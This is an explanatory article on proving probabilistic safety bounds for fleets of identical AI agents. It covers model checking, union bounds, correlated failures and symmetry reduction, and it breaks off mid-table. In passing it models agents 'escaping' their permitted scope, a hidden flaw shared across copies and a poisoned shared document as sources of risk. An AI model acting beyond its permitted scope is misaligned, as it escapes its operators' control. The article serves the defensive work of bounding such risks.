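# Verifying probabilistic safety bounds for fleets of identical AI agents

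## What it means to bound the risk of a fleet

An agent here is a program, often a language model with tools, that observes its surroundings, chooses actions and carries them out. A fleet is a set of copies of one agent that start from the same program or the same trained weights and run at the same time. A safety bound for a fleet is an upper limit on the probability that a specified bad event happens within a stated time. An example is a limit of 10% on the probability that at least one of a company's 100 agents deletes a customer's records this month.

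The main technique for proving such limits is probabilistic model checking. An analyst writes a mathematical model of the system, and a program analyzes it exhaustively to compute the probability of the bad event. The theory goes back to the 1980s, and *Probabilistic Model Checking*, by Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, lists applications from airbag controllers to cardiac pacemakers. More recently, *ProbGuard* (2025) and *SafetyDrift* (2026) both model a language-model agent as a Markov chain, the simplest kind of probabilistic model, to estimate how likely the agent is to reach an unsafe state.

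An example fleet has 100 agents, each of which is working, degraded (still doing its job, but with errors accumulating) or failed at any moment. A failed agent stays failed until the month ends. Each agent has a 0.1% probability of failing within a month, but that figure alone does not determine the fleet's risk. Even the probability that at least one agent fails can be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%.

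### States, chains and schedulers

An agent's local state is its condition at one moment, which here is working, degraded or failed. The global state consists of all 100 local states and the state of anything the agents share, such as a database or a task queue. For a real language-model agent, the local state has to represent much more. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of verification methods, lists the task state, the memory and the history of tool calls, along with labels that mark safety-relevant facts about a state, such as exposure of personal data or an overrun budget.

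A Markov chain consists of a set of states, a starting state and a table of probabilities for moving from each state to each other state in one step. The probabilities depend only on the current state, so if an agent that has degraded twice is more likely to fail than one that has degraded once, the model needs separate states for the two cases. The probability of a particular run is the product of the probabilities of its steps.

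A Markov chain assigns a fixed probability to every transition, which rarely suits agents. Nobody can put a reliable probability on what a user will ask next, or on which of 100 agents will reach a shared file first. A Markov decision process (MDP) therefore adds open choices: in each state one or more actions are available, and each action has its own probabilities for the next state. In *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues use open choices to represent an unknown environment, the order in which parallel components act, and parts of a system that are unknown or too complicated to model in detail. A scheduler is a rule that settles every open choice. It may choose at random and may take into account everything that has happened so far. An event has a single probability only once a scheduler is fixed, which turns the MDP back into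 a Markov chain.

The tutorial's running example is a system with a task to finish. A safe procedure succeeds with probability 0.3 and otherwise returns the system to the start, while a risky procedure succeeds or fails with probability 0.5 each. If the scheduler always picks the safe procedure, the system never fails. If it picks the risky procedure with probability 0.4 on the first attempt and the safe one on every later attempt, the system fails with probability 0.2. Always picking the risky procedure raises the failure probability to 0.5, the highest any scheduler can produce. A bound on an MDP has to hold for every scheduler, so a valid upper bound on this system's failure probability must be at least 0.5.

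### What a model checker computes

*An introduction to model checking* describes safety properties as requiring that "nothing bad ever happens". Liveness properties require that something good eventually happens. A fleet bound concerns the safety property that the system reaches no bad state within T steps.

A bound on risk needs a deadline, because two agents can be equally likely to fail eventually but not equally likely to fail by a given time. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) models an agent that keeps trying until it completes its task, stops safely or "escapes", meaning that one of its actions has an effect outside the permitted scope. Suppose that the agent never stops safely, and that on each attempt it completes the task with probability 0.01 and escapes with probability 0.01. Given unlimited attempts, it escapes with probability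 0.5, as does a second agent for which both probabilities are 0.10. Within ten attempts, however, the first agent escapes with probability 0.092 and the second with probability 0.446.

In the notation of PRISM, an open-source probabilistic model checker, the requirement on one agent of the example fleet reads P≤0.001 [ F≤T failed ]: the probability of reaching a state with the label "failed" within T steps is at most 0.001. For an MDP, as Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2021), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, define it, the requirement holds only if it holds under every scheduler. The computation runs backwards from the deadline. Let xₙ(s) be the highest probability, over all schedulers, of reaching a bad state from state s within n steps. If s is itself bad, xₙ(s) is 1. Otherwise x₀(s) is 0, since no steps remain, and for every larger n

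xₙ(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · xₙ₋₁(s′),

where the sum runs over all states s′ and P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. After T rounds the value at the starting state is the worst-case probability, exact up to rounding.

Without a deadline, the same procedure may never finish, so tools commonly stop it once the values barely change. Forejt and colleagues describe a case in which a stopping threshold of 0.001 halts the procedure at 0.74849, although the true maximum is 0.75. The gap of 0.00151 is larger than the failure probability of an agent in the example fleet. Because the values approach the true probability from below, stopping early underestimates the risk when the target is a harmful state. In their review, Kwiatkowska and colleagues cite later variants of the method that come with sound accuracy guarantees.

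All of these calculations are about the model. If the table gives an agent a failure probability of 0.001 but the deployed agent fails with probability 0.01, the proof is correct but the bound is wrong by a factor of ten. The lecture slides *Quest for correctness* state the general rule that model-based verification is "only as good as the model of the system", and Kwiatkowska and colleagues add in their chapter that the problem is worst for probabilities and timings, which are hard to measure. Exhaustive calculation does remove errors in analysing the model. The same chapter describes a circuit design that gets reliable output from many unreliable copies of one component. Running PRISM on it exposed an error in an earlier analytical treatment that could make the design look more or less reliable than it was.

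### Three questions about one fleet

The failure risk of a fleet can mean the probability that a particular agent fails, that at least one of the 100 agents fails, or that at least k of them fail in the same month. Which of these matters depends on the harm. If one agent can leak a secret key, a single failure is enough to cause the harm. *Keeping a Crowd Safe* (Esparza, 2014), a survey of systems made of many copies of one program, likewise counts a system as unsafe once any copy enters the unsafe state. Where agents check one another's work, a single failure may do no damage. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) analyses three agents that vote, where the vote itself goes wrong only if at least two of them make the same error.

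For agent 17 the answer is 0.001 by assumption.

If failures are independent, so that learning of one does not change the probability of another, all 100 agents survive the month with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.905, and at least one fails with probability of about 9.5%. Even without independence, the union bound (Boole's inequality) limits the probability that at least one of several events happens to the sum of their separate probabilities, here 100 × 0.001 = 10%. The sum can be too high but never too low, because it counts every month with a failure at least once and a month with three failures three times. It is exact when no two agents ever fail in the same month. If one shared flaw makes all 100 agents fail together or not at all, the probability of at least one failure is just 0.1%.

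Bouke states that if N agents each fail with probability p, the probability of at least one failure lies between p and the smaller of 1 and Np. Bouke also warns against inferring independence from the lack of a communication channel, because a shared environment, a task that is hard for every agent or a common model can correlate the failures. In the example, avoiding the independence assumption raises the figure only from 9.5% to 10%. The difference is much larger at 0.01 per agent, where independent failures would give 63% but the union bound reaches 100% and excludes nothing.

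The expected number of failures in the fleet is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, regardless of how the agents' failures depend on one another. Outcomes in which at least k agents fail contribute at least k times their total probability to this expected number, so the probability of at least k failures is at most 0.1/k.

| How the failures occur | At least 1 | At least 2 | At least 10 | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
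| Independently | 0.095 | 0.0046 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 10⁻³⁰⁰ |
| All together or not at all | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Never two in one month | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Upper limit under any dependence | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

When agents' failures tend to coincide, at least one failure becomes less likely and many failures become more likely. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) proves the corresponding result for a chain of steps, which fails if any step fails, and a redundant system, which fails only if every part does. If an operator reports only the probability of at least one failure, the fleet with a single fatal flaw can therefore look the safest, at 0.1%, even though its probability of losing all 100 agents at once is as high as possible.

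The union bound holds however the agents' failures depend on one another, but the 0.001 must be an agent's probability of failing inside the fleet, with 99 others using the same files and queues. A figure for an agent running alone may be too low. In an MDP, the 0.001 must also be the worst case over schedulers, since one scheduler can send the same hostile request to every agent.

### Probability and confidence

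For a learned agent, the 0.001 usually has to come from test runs, which introduce a second number that is easy to confuse with the risk. *ProbGuard* learns its Markov chain from recorded runs of an agent and states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sampling of runs, its estimate lies within ε of the true probability. The true probability is a property of the agent, and δ bounds how often runs sampled this way would produce an estimate that is off by more than ε. A limit of "0.001 with 95% confidence" therefore means that the test procedure, repeated many times, would yield a limit below the true risk at most 5% of the time, not that the agent is safe 95% of the time.

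More testing can tighten the limit without making the agent any safer. Li audited a two-stage system that uses language models to detect and classify network intrusions. Testing the whole system directly, with a large enough audit, gave a certified limit on its error rate 13.7% tighter than the union bound over the two stages. For the same kind of system, the certified limit was looser than the union bound when the audit was too small.

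The union bound multiplies any error in the estimate for one agent by the number of agents, so an error of 0.0005 becomes 5 percentage points for a fleet of 100. The confidence level stays the same if one estimate serves all 100 copies. A 95% confidence level for the agent is also 95% for the fleet's union bound, because only one estimate can be wrong, though an error in it affects every copy. If the 100 agents were different and each had a separate test at 95% confidence, up to five of the limits would be too low on average. Reusing one estimate avoids a lot of testing, but it is valid only if the copies are alike.

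### Too many states to enumerate

The fleet calculations so far did not use global states, because they took each agent's failure probability as given and either assumed independence or allowed for any dependence. But if a failed agent's work passes to the others, or a degraded agent corrupts a file that all of them read, the risk to agent 17 depends on the condition of the other 99. Computing that risk, or improving on the union bound, requires a model of the whole fleet.

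With 100 agents and three local states per agent, such a model has 3¹⁰⁰ global states, about 5 × 10⁴⁷, before it includes any shared environment. Verification researchers call this exponential growth in the number of states state explosion. *Symmetry Reduction for Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2006) gives the general count as Mᴺ for N components with M local states each, and puts the practical limit of PRISM's faster method at the time at roughly 10⁷ to 10⁸ states. Sixteen three-state agents have 43 million global states, and seventeen have 129 million. A tenfold increase in memory makes room for only about two more agents.

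Most of those states are near-duplicates. For example, only agent 17 has failed in one global state, and only agent 63 has failed in another. If the agents are alike, any question about the number of failures has the same answer in both states. This suggests recording only how many agents are in each local state, not which ones, or proving a property of one agent and extending it to the rest.

The shortcut assumes that the agents are identical, so that swapping agents 17 and 63 leaves every transition probability in the model unchanged. It also assumes that their joint behaviour is known, which does not follow from their being identical. One hundred identical copies, each with a failure probability of 0.001, could fail independently or all at once. Independence is a poor default assumption for copies of one model. In the experiments of *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), two agents running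 the same model failed together on 36.3% of missions, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent.

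## Identical, interchangeable, exchangeable and independent agents

Agents in a fleet can be alike in several senses, and a proof may rely on one without the others. The terms are easy to confuse because some probability textbooks use "interchangeable" to mean exchangeable, while verification researchers use it for a property of a model's transitions.

| Relation | What it describes | When it holds |
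|---|---|---|
| Identical | Programs | The agents run the same code or weights |
| Interchangeable | A model of the fleet | Swapping any two agents leaves every transition unchanged |
| Exchangeable | Random outcomes | Relabelling the agents leaves the joint probability distribution unchanged |
| Independent | Failures | Learning that some agents failed does not change the probability that another fails |

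Independence has to hold for every group of agents, not only for pairs. Otherwise an analyst cannot multiply 100 survival probabilities to get 0.999¹⁰⁰.

### From one program to a symmetric model

In *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013) define identical agents as copies of a single template. The template has a finite set of local states, one of which is the starting state, a protocol that lists the permitted actions in each local state, and a rule for the next local state. Agent i is the template with the number i attached to its states and to the actions it takes alone. The agents can also take synchronous actions, which all of them perform together.

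These agents are deterministic, since an agent's local state and action determine its next state. If all their actions were synchronous, the copies would start and remain in identical states, so if one failed, all would fail. Identical deterministic programs with the same inputs therefore cannot fail independently.

Interchangeability is a condition on the whole model. Let π be a relabelling of the agents, and let π(s) be the global state s with the local states moved to their new owners. In *Symmetry Reduction for Probabilistic Model Checking*, Kwiatkowska and colleagues require of a Markov chain that

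P(π(s), π(s′)) = P(s, s′)

for all global states s and s′. If only agent 17 is degraded, for example, its probability of failing next must equal agent 63's when only agent 63 is degraded. In an MDP, every probability distribution available in s must have a relabelled counterpart in π(s).

Copies of one template satisfy this condition only if they also stand in the same relation to one another and to their surroundings. Suppose all 100 agents run the same weights, but agent 1 has instructions to coordinate the other 99. If agent 1 fails, all work stops, whereas if agent 17 fails, only one task stops. Swapping agents 1 and 17 therefore changes the transitions, although the 99 workers remain interchangeable among themselves. An analyst can restore the full symmetry of the transitions by making the role part of each agent's local state, so that swapping two agents' states also swaps their roles.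 The initial state is still asymmetric because agent 1 always begins as the coordinator, so the outcomes become exchangeable only if the operator assigns that role uniformly at random.

Identical agents can also have equal risks without being interchangeable, because their positions differ. Suppose 100 identical agents form a ring, and each pair of neighbours shares one of 100 files. With probability 5%, one file chosen at random becomes corrupt during the month, and both agents that use it fail. Each agent uses two files, so its risk is 0.05 × 2/100 = 0.001, as in the example fleet. Agents 17 and 18 fail together with probability 0.0005, but agents 17 and 63 never fail together. Swapping agents 18 and 63 would therefore change the joint failure probabilities, although rotating the whole ring would not. The ring has 200 symmetries, counting rotations and reflections, whereas a fleet of 100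 agents in which any two can be swapped has 100!, or about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷. The ring's probability of at least two failures is 5%, the highest possible for 100 agents with these individual risks.

Unequal connections sometimes matter less in very large populations. *Mean-field limit of non-exchangeable systems* (2021) treats populations whose members influence one another with different weights. It identifies an exception in which the classical result for exchangeable members still holds, when every member receives the same total influence and starts from the same distribution. The result is that members who start out independent are nearly independent at later times if the population is large enough. This result does not help with the ring of files, where each agent depends heavily on two neighbours however long the ring is.

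### From a symmetric model to exchangeable outcomes

In a Markov chain, outcomes are exchangeable if the agents are interchangeable and the start is symmetric, for example with all agents working, or with one agent, chosen at random, degraded. The probability of a run s₀, s₁, …, s_T is the starting probability of s₀ multiplied by P(s₀, s₁), P(s₁, s₂) and so on. Relabelling the agents throughout the run leaves every factor unchanged, so the relabelled run is equally likely. Swapping the labels 17 and 63 turns the set of runs in which agent 17 fails and agent 63 survives into the set in which agent 63 fails and agent 17 survives, so the two sets have the same probability.

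*Markov Transitions and the Propagation of Chaos* gives the general result for interacting particles. If permuting the particles does not affect the transition probabilities, a distribution that starts symmetric stays symmetric. *A modified Consensus-Based Optimization model* (2025) proves a case in which each particle responds to the others only through their overall distribution. Permuting the particles does not change that distribution, so particles with independent, identically distributed starting points and independent noise remain exchangeable. The counterpart in a fleet is an agent whose behaviour depends on how many others have failed, but not on which ones.

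An MDP also has a scheduler, which can treat interchangeable agents differently. Kwiatkowska and colleagues illustrate symmetry with two processes that both start in state 0. One moves to state 1 or state 2 with probability 0.5 each, and then the other does the same. If the second process picks state 2 while the first is already there, the first moves to state 1. The model is symmetric, but the scheduler chooses which process goes first. If process 1 always goes first, it ends in state 2 with probability 0.25, while process 2 ends there with probability 0.5. Using a fair coin toss to decide which process goes first gives each a probability of 0.375 and makes the outcomes exchangeable.

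A scheduler is symmetric if relabelling the agents in the history relabels its choices in the same way. The argument for Markov chains then still works, with the scheduler's probabilities as extra factors. If a symmetric scheduler has to pick one of 100 agents with identical histories, it must give each the same probability. For a Markov chain, PRISM does this automatically by choosing among the ready commands with equal probability. In an MDP, it leaves the choice to the scheduler. An analyst who switches from an MDP to a Markov chain for convenience therefore also assumes fair scheduling, which poorly describes an attacker who keeps targeting the same agent.

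Worst-case bounds are still the same for every agent. Every scheduler has a mirror image that swaps the two processes' probabilities of ending in state 2, so the maximum probability is 0.5 for both. These maxima sum to 1, but the probability that at least one process ends in state 2 is 0.75 whichever goes first. The union bound remains valid in an MDP, but it can be loose simply because no single scheduler attains both maxima.

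### A flaw that all the copies share

Exchangeable outcomes can be far from independent. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model behind all 100 agents has a hidden flaw. If it does, each agent has a 10% chance of failing within the month, independently of the others; if it doesn't, no agent fails. Each agent's risk is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, as before, and the outcomes are exchangeable because the flaw affects every copy equally.

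The probability of at least one failure is 0.01 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰), or about 1%, compared with 9.5% if the failures were independent. A fleet with the flaw has a 97.6% probability of five or more failures, so the overall probability is about 0.98%. Assuming independence gives about 7 in 100 million, which is too low by a factor of 140,000.

| How the failures occur | At least 1 | At least 5 | At least 10 |
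|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.095 | 7 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Through the hidden flaw | 0.010 | 0.0098 | 0.0055 |
| Upper limit under any dependence | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Both fleets have an expected 0.1 failures a month. In a month with at least one failure, the independent fleet has 1.05 failures on average and the flawed fleet has ten. In the flawed fleet, only the flaw can make an agent fail, so once one agent has failed, the flaw must be present, and the probability that any other given agent fails rises from 0.1% to 10%.

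The 1% can be a frequency or a measure of the analyst's uncertainty. It is a frequency if a supplier ships a new version every month and one version in a hundred has the flaw. Over many years, about one month in a hundred will then go badly. If the agents run one fixed model, the flaw is either present or absent, and the 1% is the probability the analyst assigns to its being present. Each agent's true monthly risk is then either 0 or 10%, not 0.1%.

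Independent failures need not be exchangeable, though they always are when their probabilities are equal. Suppose 50 agents do easy work and fail with probability 0.0005 each, while the other 50 do hard work and fail with probability 0.0015 each, all independently. The average risk is still 0.001, and the probability of at least one failure is 9.522%, almost the same as the 9.521% if every agent had that risk. But a limit of 0.001 per agent is too low for the 50 agents doing hard work. If the operator later moves all 100 agents to the hard work, the probability of at least one failure rises to about 14%.

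### De Finetti's theorem

The hidden-flaw fleet is a mixture: chance first settles a common failure probability p, and then the agents fail independently with that probability. In the 1930s Bruno de Finetti proved that every infinite exchangeable sequence of yes-or-no outcomes has this form. In the version that Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*, present, there is exactly one probability distribution μ on the numbers from 0 to 1 such that, for every n, a particular pattern of m failures among the first n agents has probability

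∫ pᵐ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵐ dμ(p).

For the hidden flaw, μ puts weight 0.99 on p = 0 and 0.01 on p = 0.1. For independent failures, μ puts all its weight on p = 0.001. If the agents all fail together or not at all, μ puts weight 0.999 on p = 0 and 0.001 on p = 1. Edwin Hewitt and Leonard Savage later extended the theorem to outcomes with more than two values, which covers local states such as working, degraded and failed.

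The theorem establishes that a suitable μ exists, but not what causes p to vary. A poisoned document in a shared database could raise every agent's risk for a month and produce the same distribution as a flaw in the weights. An operator also can't learn μ by running more copies. If p is the same for all of them, a million copies give a very precise estimate of p but only one draw from μ. If none of them fail, the operator has good evidence that this version is sound but very little evidence about how often a new version will have a flaw.

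### Why a finite fleet is different

The theorem assumes an infinite sequence, so it applies to a fleet of 100 agents if and only if the fleet could be extended to ever larger exchangeable fleets without changing the joint probabilities of the original 100. That is plausible for copies that work separately, but not for copies that compete for a fixed supply of tasks, because each new agent would take work from the others.

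For the general case, Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved an approximate version of de Finetti's theorem in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980). Given that m of n exchangeable agents fail, every set of m agents is equally likely to be the set that failed, so examining k agents is like drawing k balls without replacement from an urn of n balls, m of them red. With replacement, the draws would be independent, each red with probability m/n, and averaging over m would give the kind of mixture in de Finetti's theorem. When k is small compared with n, replacement makes little difference, so the failures among the k agents approximately follow such a mixture.

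The distance between the true distribution of the k outcomes and the closest such mixture is at most 2ck/n, where c is the number of values an outcome can take. It is also at most k(k − 1)/n, however many values there are. Diaconis and Freedman also gave examples showing that neither rate can be improved. This distance is twice the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to any event, so the error in a single probability is at most ck/n and at most k(k − 1)/(2n).

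This guarantee is weak for rare failures. For two agents out of 100, the error can be as large as 0.01, ten times a single agent's risk of failure. If each agent either fails or survives, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.0001 for all 100 would require the fleet to be part of an exchangeable population of two million. Kerns and Székely (2006), in *Definetti's Theorem for Abstract Finite Exchangeable Sequences*, make a similar criticism of the limit on the error for outcomes with any number of values. That limit already allows an error of about half the largest possible distance for a dozen members of a group of 100.

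Finite fleets can also show negative dependence, where one agent's failure makes another's less likely. A mixture cannot produce negative dependence. Kerns and Székely show that under a mixture the covariance of two outcomes, which measures how far they vary together, equals the variance of the shared p, and a variance is never negative. Suppose that, with probability 10%, exactly one malicious task arrives during the month, goes to one of the 100 agents at random and makes it fail. Each agent's risk is 0.001 and the outcomes are exchangeable, yet two agents never fail in the same month. Under a mixture, the probability that agents 17 and 63 both fail would be the average of p², which is zero only if p is always zero and no agent can fail.

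The size of the group limits how negative the correlation can be. If each outcome has variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ, the total number of failures among N agents has variance Nσ²[1 + (N − 1)ρ]. Since a variance cannot be negative, ρ is at least −1/(N − 1), or about −0.0101 for 100 agents. The correlation reaches that limit when the number of failures is fixed in advance, for instance when exactly one agent must fail. In the example with the malicious task, it is only about −0.001.

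Even weak dependence between agents can make it unsafe to assume independence. If exactly one of 100 agents fails each month, and each is equally likely to be the one, then each has a monthly risk of 0.01 and at least one failure is certain. If agents with the same risk failed independently, the probability of at least one failure in a month would be 63%.

Kerns and Székely recover an exact formula for every finite exchangeable group by allowing negative weights in the mixture. If exactly one of two agents fails, the formula puts weight 2 on p = ½ and weight −½ on each of p = 0 and p = 1. The probability that both fail is then 2 × ¼ − ½ = 0, as required. Negative weights are useful for calculation, but they are not probabilities, so they cannot represent the chances of a hidden flaw.

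### Where models assume independence

Most fleet models contain an independence assumption because they are built by parallel composition, the standard operation for joining component models into one. In the definition given in *Assume-Guarantee Verification for Probabilistic Systems* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues), if two components take part in the same action and their next states have distributions μ₁ and μ₂, the combined model moves to the pair (s₁′, s₂′) with probability μ₁(s₁′) · μ₂(s₂′). If only one component takes part, the other stays in its current state. *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen, 2026) uses the same product in its definition.

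Given the current global state and the scheduler's choice, the agents' random moves in the next step are independent, but their failures over a whole month may not be. In PRISM, for example, each module (component) can read the variables of all the others, though it can write only to its own. Agent 63 can therefore become more likely to fail after agent 17 has failed and passed on its work. Any such influence must pass through the state or the scheduler, so a common cause that appears in neither has no effect in the model.

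If an analyst measures a risk of 0.001 for one agent, writes it into the template and composes 100 non-interacting copies, the results will therefore be those for independent failures. These results are wrong for a fleet with the hidden flaw, and measuring the 0.001 more precisely would not correct them.

The remedy is to include the flaw in the model's state. PRISM has global variables, which every module can read. Before any agent moves, the model sets one such variable to "flawed" with probability 0.01, and the variable then stays fixed. Each agent fails with probability 0.1 if the variable is set to "flawed" and with probability 0 otherwise. The draw needs its own first step because PRISM does not allow a command that synchronises with other modules to change a global variable. The extra variable roughly doubles the number of states, and ordinary composition then gives the right probabilities,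 which are 1% for at least one failure and 0.98% for five or more. The draw must happen once for the whole fleet. If the analyst puts it in the agent template instead, every agent draws its own flaw, and the agents again fail independently, each with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001.

Often nobody can justify a figure such as 1% for the probability that the flaw is present. The analyst can then leave open whether it is present, but the worst case is a flawed fleet, in which the probability of at least one failure is 99.997%. Another option is to use a parametric model of the kind Mertens and colleagues study, in which transition probabilities can contain unknown quantities. Each unknown has a single value throughout the model, fixed before the run begins. If all 100 copies contain the same unknown p, they all receive the same value, as they should if they share a flaw. A bound has to hold for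 every value of p in a given range, so the analyst doesn't need a distribution over that range. Checking such a bound is much harder computationally than checking a model with known probabilities.

Mertens and colleagues also study models in which each probability has its own range and can take a different value at every step. These models omit the fact that all copies share the same unknown probability. If two agents fail independently with the same unknown probability p, exactly one of them fails with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 0.5. If each agent's probability can instead vary separately from 0 to 1, one can be 0 and the other 1, so the maximum rises to 1. Both approaches give the same worst case for the probability of at least one failure, because it is highest when both agents' probabilities are at the top of the range.

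## Exact bounds for a fleet of known size

If the 100 agents of the example fleet are interchangeable, an analyst can merge global states that differ only in which agent is in which local state. This reduces the number of global states from 3¹⁰⁰ to 5,151. The technique, called symmetry reduction, is exact. The smaller model gives the same probability as the full one for any event that does not single out particular agents. Emerson and Sistla (1996), in *Symmetry and Model Checking*, were among those who developed it for models without probabilities. In 2006 Kwiatkowska and colleagues showed that it also works for Markov chains and MDPs.

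### Orbits and quotients

In a fleet of 100 interchangeable agents, all 100! relabellings of the agents leave the transition probabilities unchanged. The orbit of a global state is the set of states that these relabellings can turn it into. The state with every agent working has an orbit of one state, a state with one failed agent and 99 working ones has an orbit of 100 states, and a state with 34 working, 33 degraded and 33 failed agents has an orbit of about 4 × 10⁴⁵ states.

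The reduced model, or quotient, keeps one representative of each orbit. Kwiatkowska and colleagues find it by sorting the local states. With four agents and two local states A and B, both (A, B, A, A) and (A, A, B, A) become (A, A, A, B). Recording the counts, three As and one B, would identify the orbit equally well. If rep(t) is the representative of state t, the quotient moves from representative s to representative r with probability

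Q(s, r) = Σ P(s, t), summed over all states t with rep(t) = r.

For example, take three agents that are each working or failed. In each round, a working agent fails with probability 0.01 if no agent has failed before. If one has, the others take over its work and each fails with probability 0.1. The eight global states form four orbits, for zero, one, two and three failures. From the state with no failures, three transitions lead to states with exactly one failure, each with probability 0.01 × 0.99², so the quotient moves from zero to one failure with their sum, 0.029403. It moves from zero to two or more with probability 0.000298, and from one to two or more with probability 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The probability that at least two agents fail within two rounds is therefore

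0.000298 + 0.029403 × 0.19 + 0.970299 × 0.000298 ≈ 0.0062.

Assuming that each agent's risk stays at 0.01 regardless of the others would give an estimate of 0.0012, which is about five times too low. The same calculation for 100 such agents needs 101 states.

### Why the probabilities stay the same

The quotient is exact because every state in an orbit has the same total probability of moving into any given orbit. For a state s, a relabelling π and an orbit O,

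Σ P(π(s), t) = Σ P(π(s), π(t)) = Σ P(s, t), with each sum over all t in O.

The first step holds because π only rearranges the members of O, and the second because π leaves transition probabilities unchanged. The current orbit is therefore enough to determine the probability of each possible next orbit. Verification researchers call the full model and the quotient bisimilar, meaning that every step in either has a counterpart in the other with the same probability.

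The event must also be symmetric, meaning that relabelling the agents never turns a bad state into a good one. This is true of "at least five agents have failed" but not of "agent 17 has failed". For a symmetric event, the worst-case probability xₙ(s) of reaching a bad state within n steps is the same for every state in an orbit. This holds for n = 0 because the value is 1 in bad states and 0 elsewhere, and no orbit contains both kinds. If it holds for n − 1, it also holds for n, because every action available in s has a counterpart in π(s) that leads to each orbit with the same probability. The backward calculation therefore gives the same values on the quotient as on the full model. Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that expected costs carry over too.

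In the full model, a scheduler can use the agents' names, for example to send every hostile request to agent 17. The quotient has no names, but its worst case is no lower, because the most harmful choice depends only on the current state and the number of steps left, and states in the same orbit are equally dangerous. If earlier attacks have made agent 17 more vulnerable, its local state must include that fact, so a scheduler that is given only the number of agents in each local state can still pick an agent in that state.

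Kwiatkowska and colleagues illustrate the reduction with the two processes described earlier, which leave state 0 in turn for state 1 or state 2. If both pick state 2, the one that moved first switches to state 1. The full MDP has eight reachable states: 00, 10, 20, 01, 02, 11, 12 and 21, where the first digit is the state of process 1. In 00 the scheduler chooses which process moves first. The next state is 10 or 20 if it chooses process 1, and 01 or 02 if it chooses process 2. From 01, process 1 moves next, and the result is 11 or 21. From 02, the result is 12 if process 1 picks state 1, and 21 if it picks state 2.

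Merging 10 with 01, 20 with 02 and 21 with 12 leaves a quotient with five states. The scheduler's two options in 00 now both lead to 01 or 02 with probability 0.5 each. From 01, the quotient moves to 11 or 12 with probability 0.5 each. From 02, both outcomes belong to the orbit of 12, so the quotient moves there with probability 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The probability that one process ends in state 2 is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75 under every scheduler, as in the full model. The quotient cannot be used to find the probability that process 1 ends there, because that depends on whether process 1 goes first.

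### How many states remain

A state of the quotient amounts to a list of M counts that add up to N, one for each local state. To count these lists, draw the N agents as dots in a row and place M − 1 dividers among them to separate the local states. Each arrangement of dots and dividers corresponds to exactly one list, so the number of lists is

C(M + N − 1, N),

the number of ways to choose which N of the M + N − 1 positions hold dots. For three local states and 100 agents, this is C(102, 100) = 102 × 101 / 2 = 5,151.

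| Local states per agent | Global states of 100 agents | States in the quotient |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 101 |
| 3 | 5.2 × 10⁴⁷ | 5,151 |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ | 176,851 |
| 5 | 7.9 × 10⁶⁹ | 4.6 million |
| 6 | 6.5 × 10⁷⁷ | 97 million |
| 10 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 4.3 × 10¹² |

In 2006, PRISM's faster method could handle at most 10⁷ to 10⁸ states. Within that limit, symmetry reduction raises the largest possible fleet of three-state agents from about sixteen to between 4,500 and 14,000. For a fleet of 100, however, the limit allows only five or six local states per agent, and a hundredfold increase in memory would allow only one more.

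Symmetry reduction does not shrink the environment that the agents share. *Replication and Abstraction* (2010), a survey of symmetry in verification, multiplies the state count by the number of values each shared variable can take. The result is exact if no shared variable stores an agent's identifying number, and an upper limit otherwise. The two-valued variable for a hidden flaw doubles the count from 5,151 to 10,302. A task queue with room for 1,000 tasks would multiply the count by 1,001.

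### Building the quotient by sorting

A tool that explores states one at a time can sort each new state as soon as it finds it, and never has to store the full model. PRISM instead stores the whole transition table as a multi-terminal binary decision diagram (MTBDD), a graph that stores repeated blocks only once. A small diagram can represent an enormous table if the table is regular enough. PRISM can often build the diagram but not compute probabilities from it, because the intermediate results are irregular or the calculation needs memory for every state.

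Kwiatkowska and colleagues therefore build the diagram of the full model and then reduce it. Their algorithm sets to zero the row of every state whose local states are not in sorted order. In each remaining row, it moves every entry to the column of the corresponding sorted state and adds together entries that land in the same column. These are the sums in the definition of Q.

The algorithm moves the entries with bubble sort, which repeatedly compares neighbours and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. The state (2, 0, 1) becomes (0, 2, 1) and then (0, 1, 2). The algorithm performs each swap on the whole table at once. It splits the table into the columns where agents j and j + 1 are in order and the columns where they are not, swaps the two agents in the second part, and adds the parts together. Bubble sort is usually a poor choice because the number of comparisons grows with N²,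 but it suits decision diagrams, where swapping neighbours takes much less computation than swapping components that are far apart.

According to *Replication and Abstraction*, the more direct method of building a diagram of all pairs of states in the same orbit fails because the diagram is often too large, even for small systems. For N agents with M local states each, it has at least 2 to the power of min(N, M) nodes.

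The 2006 experiments covered four protocols and ran on a computer with 1 GB of memory. Two of the protocols were the Ethernet protocol for handling collisions (CSMA/CD) and a simple file-sharing protocol based on BitTorrent. In the other two, processes use random numbers to reach agreement. One of these, a Byzantine agreement protocol, allows for some processes behaving arbitrarily.

| Protocol | Most processes checked without reduction | Most checked with reduction | Full model at that size | Quotient at that size | Time to check the quotient |
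|---|---|---|---|---|---|
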